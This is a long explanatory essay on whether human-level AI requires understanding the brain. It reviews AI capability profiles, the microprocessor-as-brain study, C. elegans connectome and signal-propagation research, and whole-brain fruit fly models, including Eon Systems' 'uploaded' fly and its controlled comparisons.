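The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples, and that AI should combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. His argument fits the Witness results and the computer scientist Hector Zenil's remark, in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that the systems now solving old mathematical problems connect language models to symbolic tools. Supporters of language models can reply that Astra invented its own symbolic notation, so programmers may not have to add one. Even if Marcus is right, the logic and algebra that AI would need are human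 inventions, so his argument gives no reason to build an artificial insect first.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in March 2025 with 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. This is good evidence that many researchers expected to need new ideas, but those ideas needn't come from brains or animals. The transformer, for example, was a new idea that came from engineers. The survey also predates the 2026 results, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

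Zenil and his colleagues tried to design a test that doesn't treat human intelligence as the standard. It measures how well a system finds the essential pattern in data and predicts what comes next. Language models did badly as the problems became more complex, and some newer models did worse than older ones. Zenil suspects that companies tune their models to do well on tests made for people.

Zenil's results are a useful warning about relying on familiar benchmarks, but his test measures progress towards "superintelligence", which he defines as flawless and beyond human ability, so a model could fail it and still match a person. The test also reflects human values, because he chose it to measure skills useful in science, which he calls the pinnacle of human intelligence. He also says that the success of language models has moved him closer to the researchers who think pattern matching and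 more data may be enough.

### Why one ladder cannot rank insects, people and machines

Intelligence can be ranked on a single scale from insect to human only if everything higher on the scale can do what everything below it can, and current AI doesn't fit on such a scale.

| Task | Honeybee | Leading AI models, 2026 | Typical adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | No | Yes, on most FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | No |
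| Working out an unfamiliar video game | No | Often, depending on the set-up | Yes |
| Continuing to learn from daily life | Yes | Very little, once training ends | Yes |
| Getting home across open country | Yes | Not without a robot body | Yes |

The AI is above the typical adult in the first row and below the bee in the last. If the rows were combined into a single score, the ranking would depend on how much each row counted. The AI would beat both the bee and the adult if mathematics made up 90% of the score, but it would come last if getting home did.

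Even within intellectual work, AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI was puzzled in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. Sol did badly partly because it couldn't keep its earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels when it could keep that reasoning. Astra's results are uneven too. noze reports that it came last among the models in OpenAI's own tables on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

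*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) goes further and calls the comparison a category error. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, while tests compare a machine with one person working alone. They are right that an exam leaves out a great deal, but they also conclude that AI has no prospect of surpassing human intelligence, which is itself a comparison. Adding rows for cooperation and social understanding to the table, and testing each separately, would be more useful.

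A profile of this kind also shows what is missing. A machine reaches human level only when it can do everything a typical person can, so its weakest results matter more than its average. Google reported in October 2026 that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored 87% on a test of reasoning about the physical world (Financial Express, *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a model can answer questions about how to pick up a cup without being able to pick one up. Evidence on ordinary jobs is also missing, as EconoTimes noted on 28 October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from real occupations.

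## What understanding a brain would mean, and what a mapped worm has shown

Ana expects engineers to build human-level AI once scientists understand the brain. But scientists could understand a brain in several ways, some far more useful to an engineer than others. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test, because researchers published its wiring in 1986 and still can't fully explain how its 300 neurons produce its behaviour.

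### The task, the algorithm and the mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels of understanding a system that processes information: the task it performs, the algorithm (or series of steps) it follows, and the physical mechanism that carries out the steps. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a computer chip that engineers understand at every level.

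Suppose the chip adds 6 and 3. Its task is to find the sum of two numbers. Its algorithm writes the numbers in binary, here 0110 and 0011, and adds them column by column from the right, carrying a 1 when a column comes to more than 1. The result is 1001, which is 9. The mechanism is a row of circuits, one for each column, built from transistors that switch on or off depending on the voltages they receive. A shopkeeper with an abacus does the same task by a different algorithm, and a student adding binary numbers on paper uses the chip's algorithm without transistors.

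Suppose engineers want a machine that can follow one voice at a noisy party. If neuroscientists understood only the task, they could say exactly what a listener's brain works out from the sound reaching the two ears, but the engineers would still have to invent a way to do it. If neuroscientists also knew the algorithm, the engineers could write it as a program. If neuroscientists knew only the mechanism, the engineers could try to copy the circuit cell by cell.

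The engineering claim is therefore almost true by definition if "understood" means knowing the algorithm behind every human ability, because a programmer could then implement it. The remaining doubt would be whether a computer could run it fast enough. The claim is much weaker if "understood" means knowing the task. Knowing the mechanism would be enough for the emulation Sandberg and Bostrom propose, provided that knowledge covered everything that matters to how neurons behave.

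### A chip studied as if it were a brain

Many neuroscientists hope that enough data about the mechanism will reveal the algorithm. Jonas and Kording tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this map was enough to build a simulation that runs old video games.

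Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They recorded every transistor while each game started up and could disable any of them, which is more complete access than any neuroscientist has to a brain.

First they removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two of the games. Those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which one game needed and another didn't, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

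Neuroscientists often identify a neuron's role by finding what makes it fire, so Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that responded to particular levels of brightness on the screen. Some responded much more strongly to certain levels than to others. But the researchers knew the real function of the five transistors they examined in detail, and none was directly involved in setting the brightness. Their other methods also gave mixed results.

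| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, reverse signals or control the chip's small internal memories | How the groups work together |
| Comparing pairs of transistors | Almost no relationship between most pairs | Strong coordination across many transistors |
| Averaging activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
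| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several real influences between regions | A real influence during Pitfall, which it failed to detect |
| Reducing all the activity to six shared patterns | The chip's clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to process information |

None of the methods revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, a cycle most computer science students learn. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain.

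One objection to comparing brains with chips is that neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and that brains evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be cautious about the comparison, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and a clear design. The chip may be harder to study in one respect, because large mammalian brains have more specialised parts, so damage to one part may be more informative.

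A better objection is that the experiments were too crude. If the chip had repeated a single addition, removing transistors might have revealed the adder. Jonas and Kording accept this and call their own use of the methods naïve. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain. The study is therefore a good warning about the limits of these methods when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but it can't show that better experiments, or a good theory to guide them, would fail too.

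The chip also gives some support to the idea of copying brains. Its wiring map explained very little, but programmers could use it to reproduce everything the chip does because they already knew how each part behaved. Neuroscientists don't know this about neurons.

### Byrnes's argument for ignoring most of the mechanism

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that engineers can learn what they need from the brain without understanding its detailed mechanisms. He thinks brains probably do some things in ways that nobody will work out in practice. One of his examples is a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit used only 37 logic gates and relied partly on odd electrical effects, so it behaved differently on chips that were supposed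 to be identical. Evolution could have exploited similar side effects in neurons.

His best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has studied it for decades. According to a passage Byrnes quotes from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, her group has a clear map of its connections but still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work. Yet the ganglion simply produces a rhythm, which a programmer could do in a single line of code.

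Byrnes thinks the same is true of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system that finds patterns, builds a predictive model, and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. He argues that if some part of it improves learning, there must be an understandable reason, and someone who knew the reason could write a program that does the same thing. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm, because any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might help it survive some rare event.

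A reader objected that Byrnes used "key operating principles" in two senses, meaning algorithms when he discussed people and molecular details when he discussed worms. In a fair reply added to the essay, Byrnes explained that he was comparing an explanation of particular human abilities with a complete explanation of everything a worm's nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce. His surprising comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a worm's brain is harder to understand than a human's when we ask the same question about both.

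The strongest objection to Byrnes is that a programmer can easily replace the crab's circuit only because researchers already know what it does. Nobody can yet say precisely what the neocortex does when a child learns a new game after watching one round. "Builds a predictive model" describes the task, but many programs that fit this description learn far more slowly than a child. Researchers might have to study the mechanism Byrnes hopes to avoid in order to find the right algorithm.

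He also admits that inherited circuits elsewhere in the brain guide the neocortex, for example by marking human speech as something to attend to, and that these circuits may have no simple explanation. He doesn't think engineers need to understand them all to build human-level AI. If he is wrong about that, much of the advantage of his approach is lost. Today's language models are some evidence for his view, since their designers understand the training procedure far better than the networks it produces. But they show only that a simple algorithm can produce complicated abilities, and the brain's learning algorithm might not be simple. Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

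### The worm's wiring diagram and what it leaves out

The first map of the worm's nervous system took John White and his colleagues 15 years. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the job, so they traced neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the finished map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. It combined images from five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps of single worms suggest that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, so the 1986 map didn't describe the exact wiring of any one worm.

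At a public debate in 2012, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that maps like this could reveal how brains compute. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even a complete map wouldn't explain how a brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that neuroscientists still disagree, even though models based on newer maps have made some accurate predictions. Much of the disagreement is about how important the missing information is:

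- **Strength and sign.** Besides the strength of a connection, a map can leave out its sign, meaning whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. The worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with one chemical, but its overall effect is to excite AIY with another.
- **Cell properties.** Neurons respond differently to the same input because they have different ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Researchers have recorded from only a few of the worm's channel types, so modellers often borrow figures from other species.
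- **Neuropeptides.** These small signalling molecules can drift between neurons that have no synapse in common. The worm makes more than 300 of them, and researchers have found 461 pairings between a neuropeptide and a receptor.
- **Change.** Learning alters connections, and neuromodulators can strengthen some and weaken others within the same wiring. A map made from a dead animal records a single moment.

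Worm maps are often incomplete even as records of wiring, because they miss some gap junctions, the electrical connections between neurons. Marder told The Transmitter that leaving out electrical connections hides many parallel routes through a circuit. *Connectomes*, a review published in September 2026, therefore describes a simulation built from a wiring diagram as a twin of the wiring rather than of the living brain.

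### Following signals through a living worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much the missing information matters. They bred worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in a worm's head and watched the others. Their combined recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

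In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Some of the other 94% may also be connected, because the test was strict and many pairs had too little evidence either way. But some neurons joined by a synapse had no detectable effect on each other, while others affected each other strongly without any direct connection.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the wiring diagram. They took the strength of each connection from the diagram and estimated its sign from the genes active in each neuron. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But its predictions of the size of the responses scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which means that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

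The model's predictions may have been poor because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues adjusted these to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections to the map. The predictions improved but were still poor.

Randi and colleagues then studied 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals that spread between cells. If those chemicals carry signals that the map omits, neural activity in the mutants should match the wiring diagram more closely than in normal worms. It did, though the match was still poor. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons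 that seem to communicate only through chemicals released outside synapses, sometimes in under a second.

These results are good evidence that the worm's wiring diagram isn't enough to predict its brain activity, but weaker evidence about how much is missing. The worms couldn't crawl during the recordings, and when free to move, this strain crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less. Some of the model's errors may also have come from its assumptions about how neurons respond. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signals in a mammal than in a worm, because they would have to drift much further.

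The measurements are useful to modellers. Randi and colleagues could better predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms from the measurements than from the wiring.

### What worm models can do in 2026

A model works in a closed loop if its actions change what it senses next. A worm crawling towards food smells a slightly different concentration after each movement and adjusts its course. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed model of a worm's body and several models of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in the combined model ran only from the neurons to the body. The model could crawl, but it couldn't use smell to find food.

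BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body, so that the worm's movements change what it senses. The nervous system has 136 neurons with detailed branches and ion channels, and the body has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid. The simulated worm can zigzag towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. Its designers checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in real worms. The correlation between two neurons' activity, on a scale from −1 to 1, was typically off by about 0.28.

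This is still far from an emulation. The model includes about 45% of the worm's neurons, half the share that a minimal brain emulation needs. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete copy of the worm's nervous system. A real worm also learns which smells predict food, searches differently when food runs out, and sleeps.

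Quilee Simeon and colleagues have instead tried to predict the worm's brain activity without modelling its body or its wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If errors kept falling with more data as they had so far, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

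Kassan's complaint that nobody could produce a working model of even a worm is partly out of date, because models can now crawl and find a chemical. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### Different parts, same behaviour

A model worm may crawl correctly even if its parts are wrong. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion*, for example, presents a model whose unknown values came from simulated evolution. This process tried many combinations and kept those that worked, but another combination might have worked equally well.

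Marder's research on the crab and lobster stomach is the best-known evidence for this. In 2004 she and her colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one stomach circuit, each with different cell and synapse properties. Many versions with very different properties produced almost the same rhythm. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures can do the same job.

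It happens because a change in one part can cancel out a change in another. Suppose a neuron's response is its input multiplied by the strength of a synapse and then by the cell's own sensitivity:

$$\text{response} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{strength} \times \text{input}$$

In one animal, a neuron has a sensitivity of 3 and its synapse has a strength of 2. In another animal, the sensitivity is 2 and the strength is 3. Both neurons respond to an input of 1 with 6, so someone who recorded only the responses couldn't tell them apart. If a hormone then adds 1 to the synapse's strength in both animals, the first neuron's response rises to 9 and the second's to 8. A model with the wrong values can therefore match every recording so far and still give the wrong answer when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*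 (2026) identifies the same problem in circuits that produce rhythms, where neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

Degeneracy appears in a model of the dentate gyrus as well as in the stomachs of crabs. The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories distinct. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports 47 working versions of the model. Some had very similar activity but very different synapse strengths, and one worked even though one of its cell types never fired.

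The number of solutions also depends on how close a match researchers demand. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a connectome-based model for small groups of neurons that could perform a task on their own. Only one of the smallest groups it found met an error limit of 0.05, while at least three met a limit of 0.10.

Degeneracy makes it harder to recover the exact properties of one brain, because many different sets of values may fit its activity. But it is encouraging for engineers who only want a working machine, because they need to find just one of the many combinations that do the job, as long as it keeps working in new situations.

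### How many neurons researchers would need to record

Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so it matters whether a connectome and a recording of some neurons are enough to predict the activity of the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood for the brain. A "student" network had the same connections as the teacher but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their sensitivity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the others.

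With only a few recorded neurons, the student could predict the rest far better than chance. The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If 10,000 neurons always rise and fall in some mixture of five patterns, a fairly small recording may be enough to pick out all five, and the wiring then helps to show how each unrecorded neuron combines them. Without the connectome, the predictions failed, because a student with the wrong connections can match the recorded neurons while the others behave very differently.

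The theory doesn't give a fixed number of neurons to record in a worm or a human, because a brain doing one simple task may have activity with few dimensions, while a person's brain activity over a whole day could have far more. It helps researchers choose which neurons to record first, since some reveal more about the network than others. Two of the networks that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested used real wiring from fruit flies, one from a circuit that controls a larva's movement and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult is facing.

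Their result suggests that researchers may not have to record nearly every neuron, which makes emulation look more practical. But the teacher was an artificial network, and the student had the right map of its connections. In the worm, some signals travel by routes that no wiring diagram includes, so a student given the worm's connectome would start with an incomplete map.

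## What happens when a mapped fruit fly brain is run on a computer

A fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as a whole roundworm, but in some ways it is easier to model. Most of its neurons communicate with spikes, as human neurons do, and biologists have learned what many types of fly neuron do by switching them on or off in living flies. Researchers can therefore check a simulated fly against real flies, one type of neuron at a time. Since 2024 several teams have run fly connectomes as computer models, and some have put the models in simulated bodies. The models can extend the fly's mouthparts in response to sugar and stiffen a leg when something pushes it. But none of the models described here has walked on six legs without a controller that people wrote or trained.

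### The maps of the fly

The FlyWire map, which Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024, covers a female fly's brain but not her nerve cord, which drives the legs and wings much as a person's spinal cord drives the limbs. Two newer maps include both. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from another female, and the other map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, comes from a male. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the system mapped in BANC as distributed local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, so a map of the brain alone misses much of what controls the legs.

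| Map | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, 2024 | Female brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| BANC, 2026 | Female brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | 36 to 42 million, depending on how researchers filter the data |
| Male central nervous system, 2026 | Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million |

Accounts of the male map disagree about how many connections it has. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give 125 million, while other reports say over 300 million. The figures count different things, as Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, make clear in the preprint of the *Cell* paper. Their software found 46 million sites where a neuron releases a neurotransmitter and 312 million receiving sites opposite them, because one release site in a fly usually faces several receivers.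 But the team could trace both ends to a neuron that people had checked for only 40.1% of these connections:

$$312 \text{ million} \times 0.401 \approx 125 \text{ million}$$

Most of the other connections end on fragments that nobody has joined to a neuron. The paper also gives a figure of 25.6 million, which counts each pair of connected neurons once in each direction, however many synapses join them.

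Much of the threefold difference in synapse counts between the male and female flies probably comes from how the teams took their images and detected synapses. BANC has fewer synapses than FlyWire, even though both flies were female and BANC also includes the nerve cord.

The male map also helps settle how many neurons a fly has. Raji and Potter's staining method gave 199,380 for the brain alone. Berg and colleagues found only 141,780 neuron nuclei in the brain and nerve cord together, and 98.9% of them belonged to neurons they had traced and checked. Their total of 166,691 neurons is higher because it includes fibres from sensory neurons elsewhere in the body. Unless their software missed a great many nuclei, their nucleus count is closer to the truth than Raji and Potter's figure.

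### From a wiring diagram to a working model

Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known model of the whole fly brain in 2024. They treated every neuron as the same simple device and took the differences between neurons from the FlyWire map. The method has five steps:

1. Count the synapses from each neuron to every other neuron.
2. Predict from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Treat neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory.
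3. Multiply each synapse count by 0.275 millivolts, and make the result negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. This is the weight of the connection.
4. Simulate all the neurons as integrate-and-fire neurons joined by these weights.
5. Make some sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate and record which other neurons respond.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give the equations for each neuron:

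$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $g$ is the input from other neurons. The constant $\tau_m$ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and $\tau_s$ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. If the voltage rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to new input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds after it fires and adds the weight of each connection to the receiving neuron's $g$.

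A spike that reaches a resting neuron through ten excitatory synapses adds 2.75 millivolts to $g$. The voltage then rises by at most 0.43 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds after the spike arrives. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so about 16 such spikes would have to arrive together. A single spike would be enough only if it came through about 162 synapses.

Shiu and colleagues didn't train this model. They took most of its constants from earlier fly models and recordings, and chose only the 0.275 millivolts. According to Minnick and colleagues, Shiu's team set this value so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's tube-like mouthpart. The response of MN9 to sugar is therefore not an independent prediction, although it persisted when the value was changed by 30%. The harder test was to predict which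 other neurons drive feeding and which make a fly clean its antennae. Minnick and colleagues report that experiments in living flies confirmed most of these predictions.

### Does the exact wiring matter?

A model's success would mean little if a randomly connected network did equally well. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested this with the same kind of model. He first rebuilt the FlyWire version and drove its sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second. MN9 fired 91.3 times a second, against 93.3 in the original. He then ran BANC and the male map, and shuffled their wiring in several ways:

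- **Targets anywhere.** When he gave each connection a random target in the nervous system, MN9 fell silent.
- **Targets in the same broad class.** MN9 also fell silent when the new target had to belong to the same class as the old one, such as interneurons on the left of the nerve cord.
- **Targets of the same cell type.** MN9 fired at least about as fast as with the real wiring.
- **Synapse counts.** When he kept every connection but shuffled the number of synapses among each neuron's outputs, MN9 almost stopped.

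In the model, feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not on exactly which neurons of each type connect. This helps Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to emulate a typical member of a species, because the builders might not need any one animal's precise wiring.

The simulations show whether a neuron responds more reliably than how strongly it responds. Muñoz Arias found that MN9 fired about 20 times a second in BANC when he drove the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second. Minnick and colleagues used the same fly, neuron model and weight per synapse, but MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second. Their simulation had a different set of cells and about 6 million fewer synapses. Their response also disappeared when they shuffled the wiring, so both studies support the existence of the pathway.

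Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, writing down beforehand what would count as success. Seven passed, including the one that suppresses feeding when the fly tastes something bitter. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target neuron's input.

Some of the failures have a clear explanation. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump, partly through electrical connections to the motor neuron for the jump. BANC doesn't record these electrical connections, so the giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand. A living fly also extends its proboscis when its feet touch sugar, but Minnick and colleagues found that sugar-sensing neurons on the legs had no effect on MN9, and Muñoz Arias found the same in both of his maps. In the maps, the pathway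 from these neurons to MN9 is too indirect and too weak.

The models were worse at smell. A fly stores memories of smells in its mushroom body, a paired brain structure central to associative learning. An odour normally activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, so different odours can produce different patterns of activity. In the model by Minnick and colleagues, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. This happened because the model treated the chemical synapses of a group of excitatory neurons as if they worked at full strength, which created a self-sustaining loop. In a living fly, those neurons act largely through electrical connections. When Minnick and colleagues reduced the strength of the chemical synapses to 15%, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to about the natural level.

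Their model also wrongly treated the APL neuron as excitatory, because software had predicted an excitatory transmitter for it. In a real fly, APL releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA and keeps Kenyon cell activity low. Correcting this error helped less than weakening the loop.

### Training a model of the fly's vision

In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues instead used machine learning to estimate the unknown properties of neurons. They built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, connected as in the wiring diagram, and trained it to detect movement in what the simulated fly saw, without fitting it to recordings from real neurons.

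The trained network then predicted how the real neurons would respond to movement. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes these predictions as covering the activity of the whole motion pathway. Their agreement with neural recordings is more impressive because the network was not trained on any. It suggests that a connectome and a correct idea of what a circuit is for can together replace many measurements.

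This approach should work best in places like the fly's eye. Each type of visual neuron repeats many times across the eye, so one set of values can serve all its copies, and biologists already knew that the circuit detects movement. Nobody can state the task of a whole brain as precisely. A whole-brain model trained to find food, for example, might do it in a way no fly does.

### The "uploaded" fly

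In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

The company's technical account describes something more limited than the word "uploaded" suggests. The company's fly combines Shiu's brain model, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory information from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. The commands come from a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and from motor neurons that control the proboscis.

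| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Leg movements, from an existing controller trained to imitate flies |
| Turning | Signals from two types of steering neuron | Leg movements, from the same controller |
| Cleaning the antennae | A command, after virtual dust activated touch neurons | The movements, from a body controller |
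| Eating | Activity in motor neurons including MN9 | The link from that activity to the body's movement |
| Seeing | Activity copied in from the visual model | Not applicable, since vision had little effect on behaviour |

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, whose positions let someone predict a lot about what the car will do. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows that the brain model was directing a body that could already move. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and they lead to a nerve cord that Eon's model left out. Eon chose by hand how strongly each signal would affect the body. It also says that the model lacks most of what makes a fly respond differently at different times, such as hunger, hormones and learning.

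In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check whether its connectome did better than a random network. According to the article, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection applies either way, because the ability to walk came from a trained controller.

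Shiu told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon Systems writes that its results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour, so the word "uploaded" is hard to defend even on the company's own evidence. Shiu's brain model had already produced the signals for feeding and grooming in 2024, before it had a body. Eon mainly showed that the model could be connected to one.

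### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Brunton and three colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, which describes a fly body with a worm's brain. They simulated the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, with fixed connections and attached them to a simulated fly. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to turn the worm neurons' activity into leg movements, and the fly walked.

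If a fly's body can walk with a worm's connectome, walking is no evidence that the connectome in the model works like a fly's. The trained network can make up for whatever the connectome lacks. To show that the connectome contributes, a researcher has to replace it with a wrong or random one, retrain everything and show that the result gets worse.

Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but a reviewer for the journal *eLife* pointed out that they hadn't tested this. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by moving rhythmically. The trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's neurons to time the steps, and other behaviours might be harder to get from a worm. Because Eon had published so little about its method, Brunton and colleagues also had to choose their own task and training procedure. Their result is a good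 reason to demand controls, but it doesn't show how Eon's fly would do in a controlled test.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did run such controls in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They fixed their model's connections to match the FlyWire map, but trained the parts that carry information in and out, the rule by which neurons update, and a set of values for each neuron. The model first learned to imitate an artificial network that could already walk and fly, then improved through reinforcement learning. It could walk, turn and fly.

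They gave the same training to three other controllers. During the sharpest turns at walking speed, the average error in the fly's direction was

- 8.3° with the real connectome,
- 13.6° with connections shuffled so that each neuron kept the same number,
- 13.9° with an ordinary artificial neural network, and
- 125° with a completely random network.

The connectome also learned faster than the others, so fly wiring seems to be a useful starting point for learning to control a fly's body. But the shuffled version still turned fairly accurately, which supports Brunton's warning that good behaviour isn't enough to show that the wiring is right. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu's model treats it as inhibitory. At least one of these models must have the wrong sign for many neurons, yet both produced impressive results. Training can hide such a mistake by adjusting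 the rest of the model to compensate.

### Can an untrained fly find food?

Minnick and colleagues avoided the problem by not training any part of the system. They put BANC in the NeuroMechFly body, kept Shiu's constants and connected the network to the body with hand-written rules. Twenty simulated flies, differing only in their starting conditions and random input, each searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total.

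The flies reached an average of 30.25 sources. With shuffled wiring they reached 5.8, and with the mushroom body removed they reached 3.45, little better than the 2.2 of a random walk. The researchers also recorded the flies' leg commands and replayed them with the senses switched off and a slightly different starting direction. These replays reached only 2% of the sources in an average arena, so the flies had to keep responding to the smell to find the sources.

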